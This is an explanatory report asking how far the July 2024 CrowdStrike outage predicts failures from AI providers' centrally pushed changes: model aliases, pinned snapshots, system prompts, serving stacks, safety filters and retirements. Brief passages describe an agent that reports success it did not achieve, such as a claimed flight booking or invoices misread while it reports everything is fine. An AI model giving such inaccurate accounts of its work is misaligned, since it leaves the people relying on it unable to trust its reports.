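# How far the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage predicts failures from pushed AI model updates

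## The July 2024 outage and how AI services are built and changed

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), members of Congress later listed grounded flights, cancelled surgery and disrupted 911 dispatch among the effects. No attacker was involved. The update changed a file on customers' machines, as CrowdStrike did many times a day.

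Companies that train or serve AI models (providers) also change their products centrally. A provider can replace a model, reword the instructions that steer it or alter a default setting. The applications, agents and businesses that rely on the provider's model (its dependents) may get the change without doing anything. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or sending messages. Many dependents rely on the same few providers. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) run on one of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The concern is that a bad change could cause a common shock, meaning one event that causes losses to many parties at the same time. How far does the CrowdStrike outage predict what such a change would do?

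### What went wrong on 19 July

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each customer's laptops, desktops and servers to watch for signs of intrusion. CrowdStrike had two ways of changing what the sensor did, and it handled them very differently.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor software in stages. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each version went through automated and manual tests, then ran inside CrowdStrike, then went to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to keep any part of their fleet one or two versions behind.

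A content update is configuration data that CrowdStrike sends to its installed software without changing the software's code. The data are mostly patterns for the sensor to match against activity on the machine. Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day, as Adam Meyers, one of its senior vice presidents, told the House Committee on Homeland Security. The updates went "to all customers in one session", and customers could not hold them back. Meyers explained this by saying that the company had never treated the updates as code, because they were only configuration.

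The fault had been in the software for almost five months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024, which added a way to watch how Windows programs pass messages to one another. The definition of this feature listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the tests, and the first patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look at the 21st value. On 19 July, a new set of patterns required a specific value in that field. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the new patterns because it worked from the same 21-field definition. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to fetch the 21st item from a list of 20, read past the end of the list into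 invalid memory, and crashed Windows. In an ordinary application, the same mistake would probably have closed only that application, but this part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. It did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or machines that were switched off or offline for that period. Customers could keep their sensor software a version or two behind, but this did not protect them unless the older version predated 7.11, because the fault came in a content update, which they could not control.

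A count of machines, or a market share, would have been a poor guide to the harm caused by the CrowdStrike outage. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the wide damage to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run critical services. CrowdStrike's own customer list supports this explanation, since in April 2024 the company protected 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage hit a quarter of the Fortune 500 and cost $5.4 billion, figures that Representative Eric Swalwell cited at the hearing.

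### Seventy-eight minutes to revert, ten days to repair

A rollback returns a service to its earlier version. CrowdStrike's quick rollback stopped more machines from crashing, but was not enough to restore those that had already crashed. Those machines had to stay running long enough to download the corrected file, and many crashed again before they could. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised rebooting to give the machine another chance to download the file. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode, find the bad file and delete it.

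Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* lists twelve steps for each machine. If the customer had encrypted the drive, Windows could also prompt for a recovery key, which someone had to look up on another device. Some customers recovered their machines just by restarting them repeatedly. Representative Mike Ezell of southern Mississippi pointed out at the hearing that a rural office might wait days for the right technician.

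CrowdStrike offered an automated repair from 22 July, and Meyers testified that most of the recovery came through it. By the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery, though the overall figure does not show which customers were still waiting after ten days.

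CrowdStrike's analysis ends with six findings. Five concern the mismatch and the checks that missed it. The sixth is that content of this kind should go out by staged release, which means sending a change to a small group first and expanding to more users only if measurements stay good. CrowdStrike now sends new content to internal users and then early adopters before general release, waiting at each stage to collect data. Customers can also delay or refuse updates.

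Mark Green, who chaired the full committee, thought this one change would have prevented the outage, and he was probably right. The bad file crashed a machine the next time Windows notified the sensor of a message between programs, so even a first group of a few hundred machines would have crashed almost at once, revealing the problem without anyone needing to know about the 21st field.

### The layers of an AI service

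An AI service also consists of parts that different people change in different ways. The most basic part is the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. The weights determine how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text before it. They are stored in a file and have no effect until software uses them to run the model.

The serving stack is the routing, hardware and low-level software that run a model and return its output. Faults in it can make a model's answers worse, as Anthropic found in 2025. The company serves Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimisations, according to an Anthropic explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). When users complained of worse answers that August and September, Anthropic found three separate infrastructure faults, as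 InfoQ (2025) reported. One was in the routing of requests, another was in the configuration of some servers, and the third was in a compiler, the tool that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip.

Outsiders can measure this effect for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and host. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a statistical test to compare output from commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with output from the weights Meta had released. The test detected a difference for 11 of 31 services. A host might compress the weights to save money, add a watermark or train the model further, possibly without telling anyone. The figures date from the summer of 2024 and cover four models, so the share may well be different now, but they show that models offered under the same name can behave differently.

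Li, He and colleagues (2026) built a definition around this point in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, using request logs and measurements from the last quarter of 2025. They call what a customer actually uses a "service object."

$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

where $v$ is the model version, $p$ the provider, $\pi$ the protocol for requests, $W$ the amount of text that one request may hold, $C$ the price, $L$ the speed, $R$ the reliability and $t$ the time of measurement. The last term matters most here. A customer who changes nothing can still have a different service next month, because $t$ has moved and the provider may have altered any of the others. Their data cover speed, limits, prices and error handling much better than they cover the quality of answers, so they are evidence that services vary and drift, and weaker evidence that the answers do.

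The API (application programming interface) sits above the serving stack and lets outside software send requests in a set format and get output back. Each request names a model. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) gave developers the name "claude-fable-5-2" to use in requests. Some names refer to pinned snapshots, which are dated model versions that a customer can keep using until the provider retires them. Others are floating aliases, which the provider can point to a new version without the customer doing anything. Pinning a snapshot is similar to holding a CrowdStrike sensor at an older version, and it leaves a similar gap, because the serving stack underneath may still change.

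The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before any user input. Anthropic puts one at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps and revises it from time to time. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that these revisions do not apply to the API, where developers supply their own system prompts.

The system prompt is one part of the harness, the software around a model that also supplies its memory, tools and default settings. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the common formula, "Agent = Model + Harness", and notes that two products on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. Sometimes the provider writes the harness, as Anthropic does for its coding agent Claude Code, and sometimes a dependent writes its own.

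This layer can go wrong while everything below it works. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a new default setting, a harness bug and one added line in the system prompt made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, while the API was unaffected. The top layer is the application or agent that people use.

### One invoice through the layers

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The manufacturer's developers wrote the harness and rent the model from a provider through its API. A supplier emails a $4,200 bill for steel brackets. The agent then runs the same loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, but with accounting tools instead of programming tools.

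1. The harness assembles a request. It includes the company's instructions (match every invoice to a purchase order, ask a person about anything over $10,000), a list of tools that the model may call, the text of the invoice and the name of a model.
2. The provider's API server turns the request into a prompt, the full text that the model will process. OpenAI's server decides the order of the opening parts and writes the system message, which carries more weight than the customer's instructions. The manufacturer therefore does not control every word that goes into the model.
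3. The serving stack picks a machine, converts the prompt into tokens (numbers that stand for fragments of text) and runs the weights on them. New tokens come out one after another, and the stack converts them back into text.
4. The output is either a final message or a request to use a tool. This time it is a request to search the purchase orders for the supplier's name. The harness does the searching, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the provider.
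5. The cycle repeats. The search has turned up a matching order, so the next output is a request to schedule the payment, and the one after that a request to email the supplier. If the prompt grows too long for the model, the harness swaps the earlier exchange for a shorter version.
6. Finally the model produces a message with no tool request in it, reporting that it has matched the invoice and scheduled the payment. The loop stops.

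Processing a single invoice thus takes several requests to the provider's systems, and a harder job takes many more. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. Each additional request gives a rare fault another chance to affect the job. If one request in a hundred goes wrong at random, a job that needs twelve requests has about an 11% chance of hitting the fault at least once ($1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 0.11$).

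The closing message can also differ from the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may report that it has booked the flight, but the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the manufacturer, the test is whether the right sum goes to the right account.

If the provider makes a bad change, the model might start to misread some invoices, for example by taking the order number for the amount. The cause could be new weights, a misrouted request or a reworded system message, and none of these need cause a crash. The harness still receives well-formed tool requests and carries them out, and the agent keeps reporting success. This is a behavioural fault, in which the system keeps running but its answers or actions get worse. CrowdStrike's customers could see from their blue screens that something was wrong, but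 the manufacturer would see an agent that appears to be working normally.

The manufacturer may also be unable to fix the problem from its own side. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents AI products as a directed graph, in which each node is a model or dataset and each arrow runs from a component to what somebody builds from it. Hopkins and colleagues point out that updating one component may break those downstream or make them behave unexpectedly. They also define a worse case, dispersed control, in which after an upstream change the downstream organisation cannot restore the old behaviour by adjusting its own component. The manufacturer would then be unable to get the old agent back by rewriting its instructions. The paper illustrates dispersed control but does not count how often it happens.

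They add that an organisation usually knows the components it builds on directly, but not everything those components depend on. If the manufacturer had bought its invoice agent from a software vendor, it might not know which model the agent used, let alone that the model had changed.

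## Three views of what the outage predicts

People who write about the risk of a bad AI update disagree about what the CrowdStrike outage predicts. Some think the outage is a close precedent, because one supplier's fault reaches everyone who depends on that supplier. Others give reasons to expect a milder fault, mainly that the provider can restore the old version on its own servers. A third group expects an AI fault to be harder to handle, because a changed model can keep running while it makes worse decisions.

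Only a few writers compare the two cases directly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, did so within days of the outage in *On the CrowdStrike Incident*. Guy Carpenter's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, followed in August. Peter Bassill, whose company supplies an AI security product, wrote the longest comparison, in an undated post that seems to be from that autumn. Most other writers argue only that many businesses rely on a few models, so a fault in one model would affect many businesses at once. That argument does not depend on the outage. The outage shows that such a failure can happen and can cost billions, but not whether an AI service would fail in the same way.

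### The case for a close precedent

Some of the broadest reviews of AI risk make the structural claim. In the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a widely used model as a possible single point of failure, because its faults reach every application built on it. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), made the same point about finance, cybersecurity and defence. It also explains that there are so few suppliers because a leading model needs a very large investment before it earns anything, and each new customer then lowers the cost per customer, which favours companies that are already big. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on how to insure AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the share of deployments that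 depend on three providers at over 80%.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the dangers of networks of AI agents. One reason they give for the homogeneity is that training a model is expensive but copying it is easy, so a developer can spread the cost over millions of copies. The copies have the original's faults as well as its abilities. Their answers vary with the input and partly by chance, so they are less uniform than the machines that crashed in July 2024, but a model that has become worse at reading invoices will be worse at it for every customer.

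Using the same model everywhere also weakens the checks a business might rely on. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents that share a model also share its blind spots. They can all go wrong on the same unusual input, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. For example, the manufacturer whose agent pays suppliers' invoices might have a second agent approve the payments. If both agents run on the same model, an update that makes one read the order number as the amount may well do the same to the other, and the second agent would then approve the wrong payment.

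Guy Carpenter's comparison with CrowdStrike is mostly about privileges. The paper describes an AI vendor as a single point of failure for all its customers, but adds that AI is moving into security work, which needs the kind of high-level access CrowdStrike's software had. Security products could already quarantine machines, cut off network access and reset passwords without a person approving each step. A faulty model in such a product could do damage without crashing anything, by using powers the customer had deliberately given it.

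Much of this argument comes from the insurance industry, because insurers pay for one customer's accident out of the premiums of customers who had none that year, and this fails when the accidents all happen at once. According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure further up the supply chain that caused a thousand losses at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) formalizes the argument by treating a bad model update as a common shock whose cost does not average out across the agents that share the model.

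Another view is based on incentives. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, an essay Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote the week after the outage, blamed the market more than the programmers. Spare systems, slow releases and limited access to customers' machines all cost money in the short term, while a supplier that fails pays only a fraction of what its failure costs everyone else. They therefore expected that "there will be a next CrowdStrike". They did not discuss AI, but their reasoning is not specific to security software, and AI providers face the same trade-off between speed and care.

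These arguments are convincing about how far a fault could spread, but much less convincing about how much it would cost. A bad update could reach a thousand businesses and disrupt most of them for only an afternoon. Market share doesn't show how large the losses would be, and it didn't for CrowdStrike either. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 report from the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, count a "bad update" among the events that could hit many companies together, but they admit that insurers lack the data to estimate the losses. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily whether the company uses it to draft emails or to move money.

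### The case for a milder fault

Recovery from the CrowdStrike outage took about ten days because the damage was on customers' own machines. A hosted AI model runs on the provider's machines, so if the provider switches back to the old version, customers get it with their next request and do not have to repair their own computers.

This argument draws mostly on people who were writing about other subjects. The underlying contrast comes from the analyst firm Constellation Research, which wrote about the outage without mentioning AI. It said that public cloud companies release changes gradually, try them in small zones first and can reverse them very quickly, and that CrowdStrike was not that kind of company.

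Other outages fit the contrast fairly well. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) compares the CrowdStrike failure with several faults at companies that run their own servers. Cloudflare's public DNS service, which helps computers find websites, failed worldwide for about 62 minutes in July 2025. A Google outage that year had a similar root cause to CrowdStrike's but more limited effects. Facebook took longer to recover in October 2021, six to seven hours, after a command meant to check network capacity disconnected all of its data centres from the internet. Central control therefore does not guarantee a quick repair, but Facebook's repair still took far less than ten days. The comparison is limited because these services went down, so their engineers did not have to work out whether anything was wrong.

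Trout and colleagues, in the same report that warns about concentration, give two reasons why one provider's fault might not take everything down. First, each provider runs several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower ones that reason at length, and these tend to fail in different ways, so a bad change to one family would not affect customers of the others. Second, most developers of AI applications keep a "hot backup", a connection to another provider's model that is ready to take over. Customers who rent a model directly can sometimes also avoid a new version by staying on a pinned snapshot.

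These protections would make a large difference if they work as described. But the report gives no figure for how many developers have a hot backup, and a backup helps only if something triggers the switch. Trout and colleagues themselves say that existing failover arrangements are mainly for managing load. A system built to switch when a provider returns errors or slows down would not switch because the provider's answers got worse.

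A more general argument is that people can usually undo the effects of a cyber incident. *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS), describes a 2025 CAS meeting where speakers from Guy Carpenter discussed this idea, which is associated with the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Because a company can restore its data and restart its computers, the largest possible loss is smaller than it would be if the damage were permanent, as when a factory burns down. One of the speakers, Jess Fung, was not sure that this would hold for AI. Fung cited a case in which ChatGPT reportedly invented a claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his children, and OpenAI could apparently block the claim but not erase it from its training data. A bad update is a different problem because the provider can withdraw it, but restoring the service is still a separate task from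 undoing the update's effects.

The firmest statement that the danger was small came from the same meeting. Guy Carpenter had asked the two leading firms that model cyber catastrophes, CyberCube and Cyence, and both agreed that AI was not yet a single point of failure. Businesses did not use it widely enough, or depend on it for enough of their revenue, for one failure to cause widespread losses. This judgment was based on how much businesses used AI at the time, and it now looks outdated. Trout and colleagues report that spending by large organisations on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. By 2026, CyberCube's own report had a category for AI as a single point of failure, on the grounds that thousands of organisations now relied on a handful of models.

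*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, a philosophical paper by Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan (2026), gives a better reason to be careful with the precedent. It examines the worry that everyone will make decisions such as hiring or lending with the same algorithm. People often support this worry by pointing to farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. Hedden and Raghavan object to relying on such a quick analogy, and they argue that one algorithm combining many others can do at least as well as the many used separately. They address the quality and fairness of decisions, and do not show that a bad update would be mild. But their warning about analogies also applies to CrowdStrike, since two systems can both have a single supplier and still break and recover differently.

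Switching supplier is the protection with the most evidence against it. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had disruptions at the same time on 3 September 2026, so a programmer who relied on one could not simply switch to another. Anthropic's incident lasted almost three hours and affected its apps, API and coding agent. None of the companies has published a cause. The timing may have been a coincidence, or the services may have shared a supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on.

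Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated financial markets in which AI agents traded on misleading information. Two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. This is evidence against the idea that using several suppliers makes errors independent. It is less relevant to a bad update, because a change that one company makes to its own model does not affect a competitor's, so a customer who knows that an update is at fault would still gain by switching.

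Adding suppliers can even make a stoppage more likely, depending on how a business combines them. Mowshowitz gives the example of a company that uses five AI systems, each the best at one part of a job, and cannot easily replace any of them. A serious fault in any one then stops the whole job.

### The case for a fault that is harder to handle

Bassill accepts that an AI update could spread as widely as CrowdStrike's did and argues that the result would be worse. His example is security software in which a hosted AI model judges whether activity on a company's network is an attack. He gives three reasons.

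1. A changed model changes decisions. A conventional security tool matches known patterns, so a bad update breaks the matching. An AI model gives verdicts, and after an update it may give a different verdict on the same evidence. Bassill thinks this is harder to detect because there is no clean baseline for comparison. If the software flagged 40 logins on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, the attackers may have had a quiet day or the model may have become worse.
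2. The model's reasoning is opaque. Engineers can find out within minutes why a pattern-matching tool is raising false alarms, according to Bassill, but with a language model it takes hours or days, and sometimes they never fully explain what changed.
3. The customer often cannot go back. CrowdStrike's method of distribution at least allowed, in principle, for staged releases and for customers to stay on a version they knew to be good. In most cases, a customer of a hosted model could not ask for yesterday's model, and had to wait for the supplier to fix the new one.

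Bassill is promoting a competing product, his company's EmilyAI, which is meant to fix the weaknesses he finds in hosted products. EmilyAI runs on hardware at the customer's site and tests each new model on live traffic beside the current one before the new model's verdicts count. It also stores recent traffic so that staff can run it through an older model, and it can restore an earlier model with a single command. Bassill gives no measurements to support his estimates of how long debugging takes.

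His reasons still deserve attention. The point about decisions is the strongest because it follows from what a model does, regardless of the product. The point about going back is weaker as a contrast with CrowdStrike, whose customers could not hold back content updates in July 2024 and so were in the same position as the AI customers he describes. His own product also suggests that this problem comes from how suppliers choose to offer their models, and that they could choose differently.

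*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026), a framework that classifies how AI systems fail inside organisations, supports the view that these failures are hard to diagnose. One entry is the "silent model update", in which a provider changes the weights and the customer's records show no change. Another describes what may happen next. The updated model's output stays the same on average but varies more, so software that needs the output to stay within fixed limits begins to fail occasionally. Finding the cause takes weeks because the failure looks like a bug in that software.

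The manufacturer could have this problem with its invoices. Suppose its accounting software accepts a payment only if the amount matches the purchase order to the cent. After an update, the model sometimes rounds the amount, and the software rejects a few payments a day. The accounting team would probably first look for the error in its own software. CrowdStrike's customers could trace their failures far more easily, because so many machines crashed at once that the common cause was obvious.

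Mowshowitz wrote that any plan for AI safety has to allow for people showing as little caution as CrowdStrike did, even though it was a security company whose customers had given it deep access to their machines. Nobody tried the update on a test machine first, although they could have. CrowdStrike's share price fell by only 11% on the day, so he expected the company to keep most of that access.

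This is a problem for anyone who expects AI faults to be mild, because that expectation relies on companies setting up precautions such as quick rollbacks and backups, and using them when needed. But the remark is a warning drawn from one company's conduct, and it cannot show how carefully AI providers release their updates. Mowshowitz was also describing a future accident somewhat different from a bad model update. In his example, an AI system writes faulty code, a person fails to catch it, and the code goes out to everyone untested.

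### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. How many dependents change at once? People who see a close precedent assume that a bad update would reach nearly everyone who uses the provider. Pinned snapshots and separate model families could mean that it reaches only some of them.
2. What access do the dependents hold? Guy Carpenter compares AI in security work with software that had deep control over its customers' machines. Many other AI applications can only produce text for a person to read.
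3. How soon does somebody notice the fault? A provider can reverse a change quickly only after it knows that something is wrong, and Bassill expects this to take much longer when the system keeps running.
4. What does a rollback repair? Going back to the old version restores the service. It may do nothing about the payments, messages and deleted files that the faulty version has left behind.
5. Do the losses fall on everyone together? Kalinich fears a thousand losses at once. Backups, different uses of the same model and differences in when customers notice could spread the losses out or prevent some of them.

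## Which AI changes reach many users at once

The number of systems that change at once depends on what the provider changed and, in some cases, on the model name in the customer's code. If the developers of the manufacturer's invoice agent used a floating alias rather than a pinned snapshot in their requests, the agent gets a new model without anyone at the company asking for it. Their choice doesn't affect whether the agent gets a new safety filter.

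### New models and the names that point to them

Each of Google's "latest" names is a floating alias for the newest release of one type of model, which may be a preview or an experimental version. Google switches the name to the new model with every release and promises customers two weeks' notice by email. According to Google's release notes, "gemini-flash-latest" moved to a new model on 21 January 2026 and to another on 19 May. Every agent that used this name, such as an invoice agent, would have changed models twice in four months.

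OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists five updates to the alias between its launch in May 2026 and late November. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. It also switches some names without "latest" in them to newer versions. On 13 January 2026, it switched "gpt-realtime-mini", the name of a voice model, to a snapshot released four weeks earlier. Customers could still get the old version by adding its October 2025 date to the name.

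Anthropic used to move its aliases to a new snapshot, typically within a week of the snapshot's release, according to the company's *The next generation of Claude Models*. It stopped making such aliases with the 4.6 generation in early 2026. Newer names such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" have no date but still refer to a pinned snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it "a common misconception" that these names follow the newest model, so some customers evidently don't know which kind of name they are using.

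Providers do not always make it easy to find out which model a name points to. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the public documentation of nine providers. All nine had versioned names, but only five documented names that a customer could pin, and only two listed the snapshots their aliases currently pointed to. DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months.

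A new pinned snapshot reaches API customers only when they ask for it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it kept Fable 5.1 available under its own name. Customers switch over weeks or months, as in an informal staged release, so the early ones may find a fault before the rest switch.

Google broke this pattern on 8 October 2026, when it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stable model released only eight weeks earlier, and announced that requests for it now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also rerouted requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. In its guide, Google advises using a specific stable model for most production applications and gives "gemini-3.5-flash" as the example, so developers who followed the example got a different model. The release notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have sent one by email. In the guide, Google promises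 only that stable models "usually don't change".

### What happens when a model retires

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but warns that it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Both companies email customers who are using a model that is due to be retired.

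Actual notice can be shorter than promised. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models would shut down in three months, and a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was less than the required notice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for this shutdown in its list of retirements. Google announced in its release notes that it would shut down its Gemini 3 Pro preview in 11 days, although it promises two weeks' notice for previews.

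Retirement of a model is the change most likely to stop many dependents on the same day, because requests that name the old model normally fail with an error after the retirement date. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for edits that replaced a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of these replacements after the shutdown date. The median replacement came 39 days late. In the week after three of Anthropic's retirements, developers made about 25 times as many replacements as in a normal week.

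The 82% figure overstates how many working applications broke. Two people read a sample of the late replacements and classed only 40% as repairs to something in production. Many of the others were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, perhaps because nobody was using the application at the time. But popular projects, with many GitHub stars, were just as late as projects with none.

Longer notice seems to help. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down its Assistants API, and 13% of the developers who moved off it did so after the shutdown. For Anthropic's retirements, which had between 60 and 114 days' notice, the figure was 89%. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late replacement by around 60%. The evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because 97% of replacements for one OpenAI vision model were late despite six months' notice. The Assistants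 API was also unusual because leaving it meant rewriting code, which developers may plan further ahead for.

An error is easy to notice unless the customer's own software hides it. About 8% of the genuine replacements in Kim's sample involved a silent failure, where the application caught the error and kept running. One dog-breed identification app, for example, returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

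Retirement also limits how long pinning can keep customers from changing models at the same time. Everyone on the old snapshot has to leave by the same date, and most move to the same successor. Only 8% of the replacements that named a new model moved to a different provider, and the rest typically used the successor the provider recommended. If that successor had a fault that earlier users had missed, many businesses would encounter it within a few weeks of one another.

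### Changes around the model

A provider can greatly change its service without modifying the model's weights. The system prompt is the easiest part to edit because it is ordinary text. A new prompt takes effect for everyone who uses the provider's own app, often from their next conversation, and they cannot switch back to the old one. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so these edits mostly don't affect them.

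A changed default affects everyone who left the setting alone. One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026, users could raise it again but most did not. OpenAI's API default went from medium effort for GPT-5 to none for GPT-5.1. A developer who had never set the effort would have turned off the model's reasoning by accident when switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

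Customers can normally protect themselves by setting the value explicitly, but even this can fail. For about three weeks after OpenAI released an image model in December 2025, the model edited pictures at high fidelity for customers who had asked for low fidelity.

Changes to the serving stack reach both pinned and unpinned customers. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, without changing the weights. Faults can reach customers the same way. On 25 September OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into something the model can process. The bug had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier, worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised customers to repeat their tests and retry any affected work. If the manufacturer's agent had been reading scanned invoices with GPT-6 Sol that week, the model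 name it used would have been the same before and after the fix.

A safety filter is a separate check that can block a request or an answer. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. They also found that none of the nine providers tied its content policy to particular model versions. The policies cover the whole service, so a provider could tighten a filter for customers on every version at once. A filter can also interrupt an agent's work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with monitoring that can stop an agent's conversation for review. A monitor that wrongly began to treat supplier payments as suspicious could halt the invoice agent halfway through a job.

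| Change | Who receives it | How fast | Is the customer told? | Can the customer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights behind a floating alias | Everyone who uses the alias | On the first request after the switch | Two weeks ahead by email for Google's "latest" names; OpenAI records switches in its changelog | Yes, by naming a pinned snapshot, if the provider offers one |
| New pinned snapshot | API customers who ask for it | Over weeks or months, as each customer moves | Yes, at launch | Yes, until the old snapshot retires |
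| System prompt edit | Users of the provider's own app | Often from the next conversation | Sometimes; Anthropic publishes its prompts, and xAI promised to in 2025 | No, but API developers write their own |
| Changed default, such as reasoning effort | Everyone who left the setting alone | At once in an app; often with a new model on the API | Usually, in the app or in release notes | Usually, by choosing a value |
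| Serving-stack change | Everyone whose requests use the changed part, including pinned customers | As fast as the provider installs it | Sometimes, and sometimes only after a fix | Rarely, without changing host |
| Safety filter | Possibly every customer of the service, including pinned customers | As fast as the provider installs it | Seldom; two of nine providers flag safety-related changes in their release notes | Rarely, without changing host |
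| Retirement of an old model | Everyone still using it | On the announced date | Yes, usually weeks or months ahead | No, though some cloud hosts keep a model longer |

The largest gap in the evidence is how many customers use each kind of name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish the share of their traffic that goes to pinned versions, so an outsider cannot estimate how many dependents a bad alias switch would reach. Kim's data come closest to filling this gap. In 94% of the replacements, developers had to edit their source code to change the model's name, but that name could have been an alias or a snapshot. The sample also leaves out customers whose alias moves to a new model automatically, because it was found by searching for edits and they have nothing to edit.

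### Held-back sensors and pinned models

The closest parallel with July 2024 involves customers who thought they had chosen to delay updates. Customers who delayed CrowdStrike's sensor software also delayed the machine-learning models that came with it, but they still received content updates through a separate channel.

A customer who pins a Claude model also controls only some of the changes they receive. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for as long as the model name exists, but it can still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token from the possibilities the model has scored. Anthropic expects the resulting differences to be minor and occasional. But it tells customers that if a previously stable model starts to behave unexpectedly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

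Developers are usually advised to pin the model version, which fixes the weights but, according to Anthropic, not the safety filters. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common weaknesses in software built on language models, gives this advice because an alias allows weights, prompts and safety filters to change without notice.

CrowdStrike did not count a content update as code. Similarly, AI providers do not count a new routing rule or filter setting as a new model, so the model name stays the same. Customers then have no version number to compare when something goes wrong. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let an outsider confirm that the service behind a name was the one the provider had evaluated.

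CrowdStrike's customers can now delay content updates, and the company promised to publish release notes for those updates. Anthropic's guidance on versions doesn't describe a way for customers to delay infrastructure updates, so a business that pins an AI model may have less control over when updates arrive than a CrowdStrike customer does.

The comparison with CrowdStrike is weaker for developers who call the API directly. They supply their own prompt and settings, so the changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 did not affect them. CrowdStrike's customers could not similarly supply their own content for the sensor. Developers who build on a provider's finished agent remain the most exposed to edited prompts and defaults, because the provider also runs the harness.

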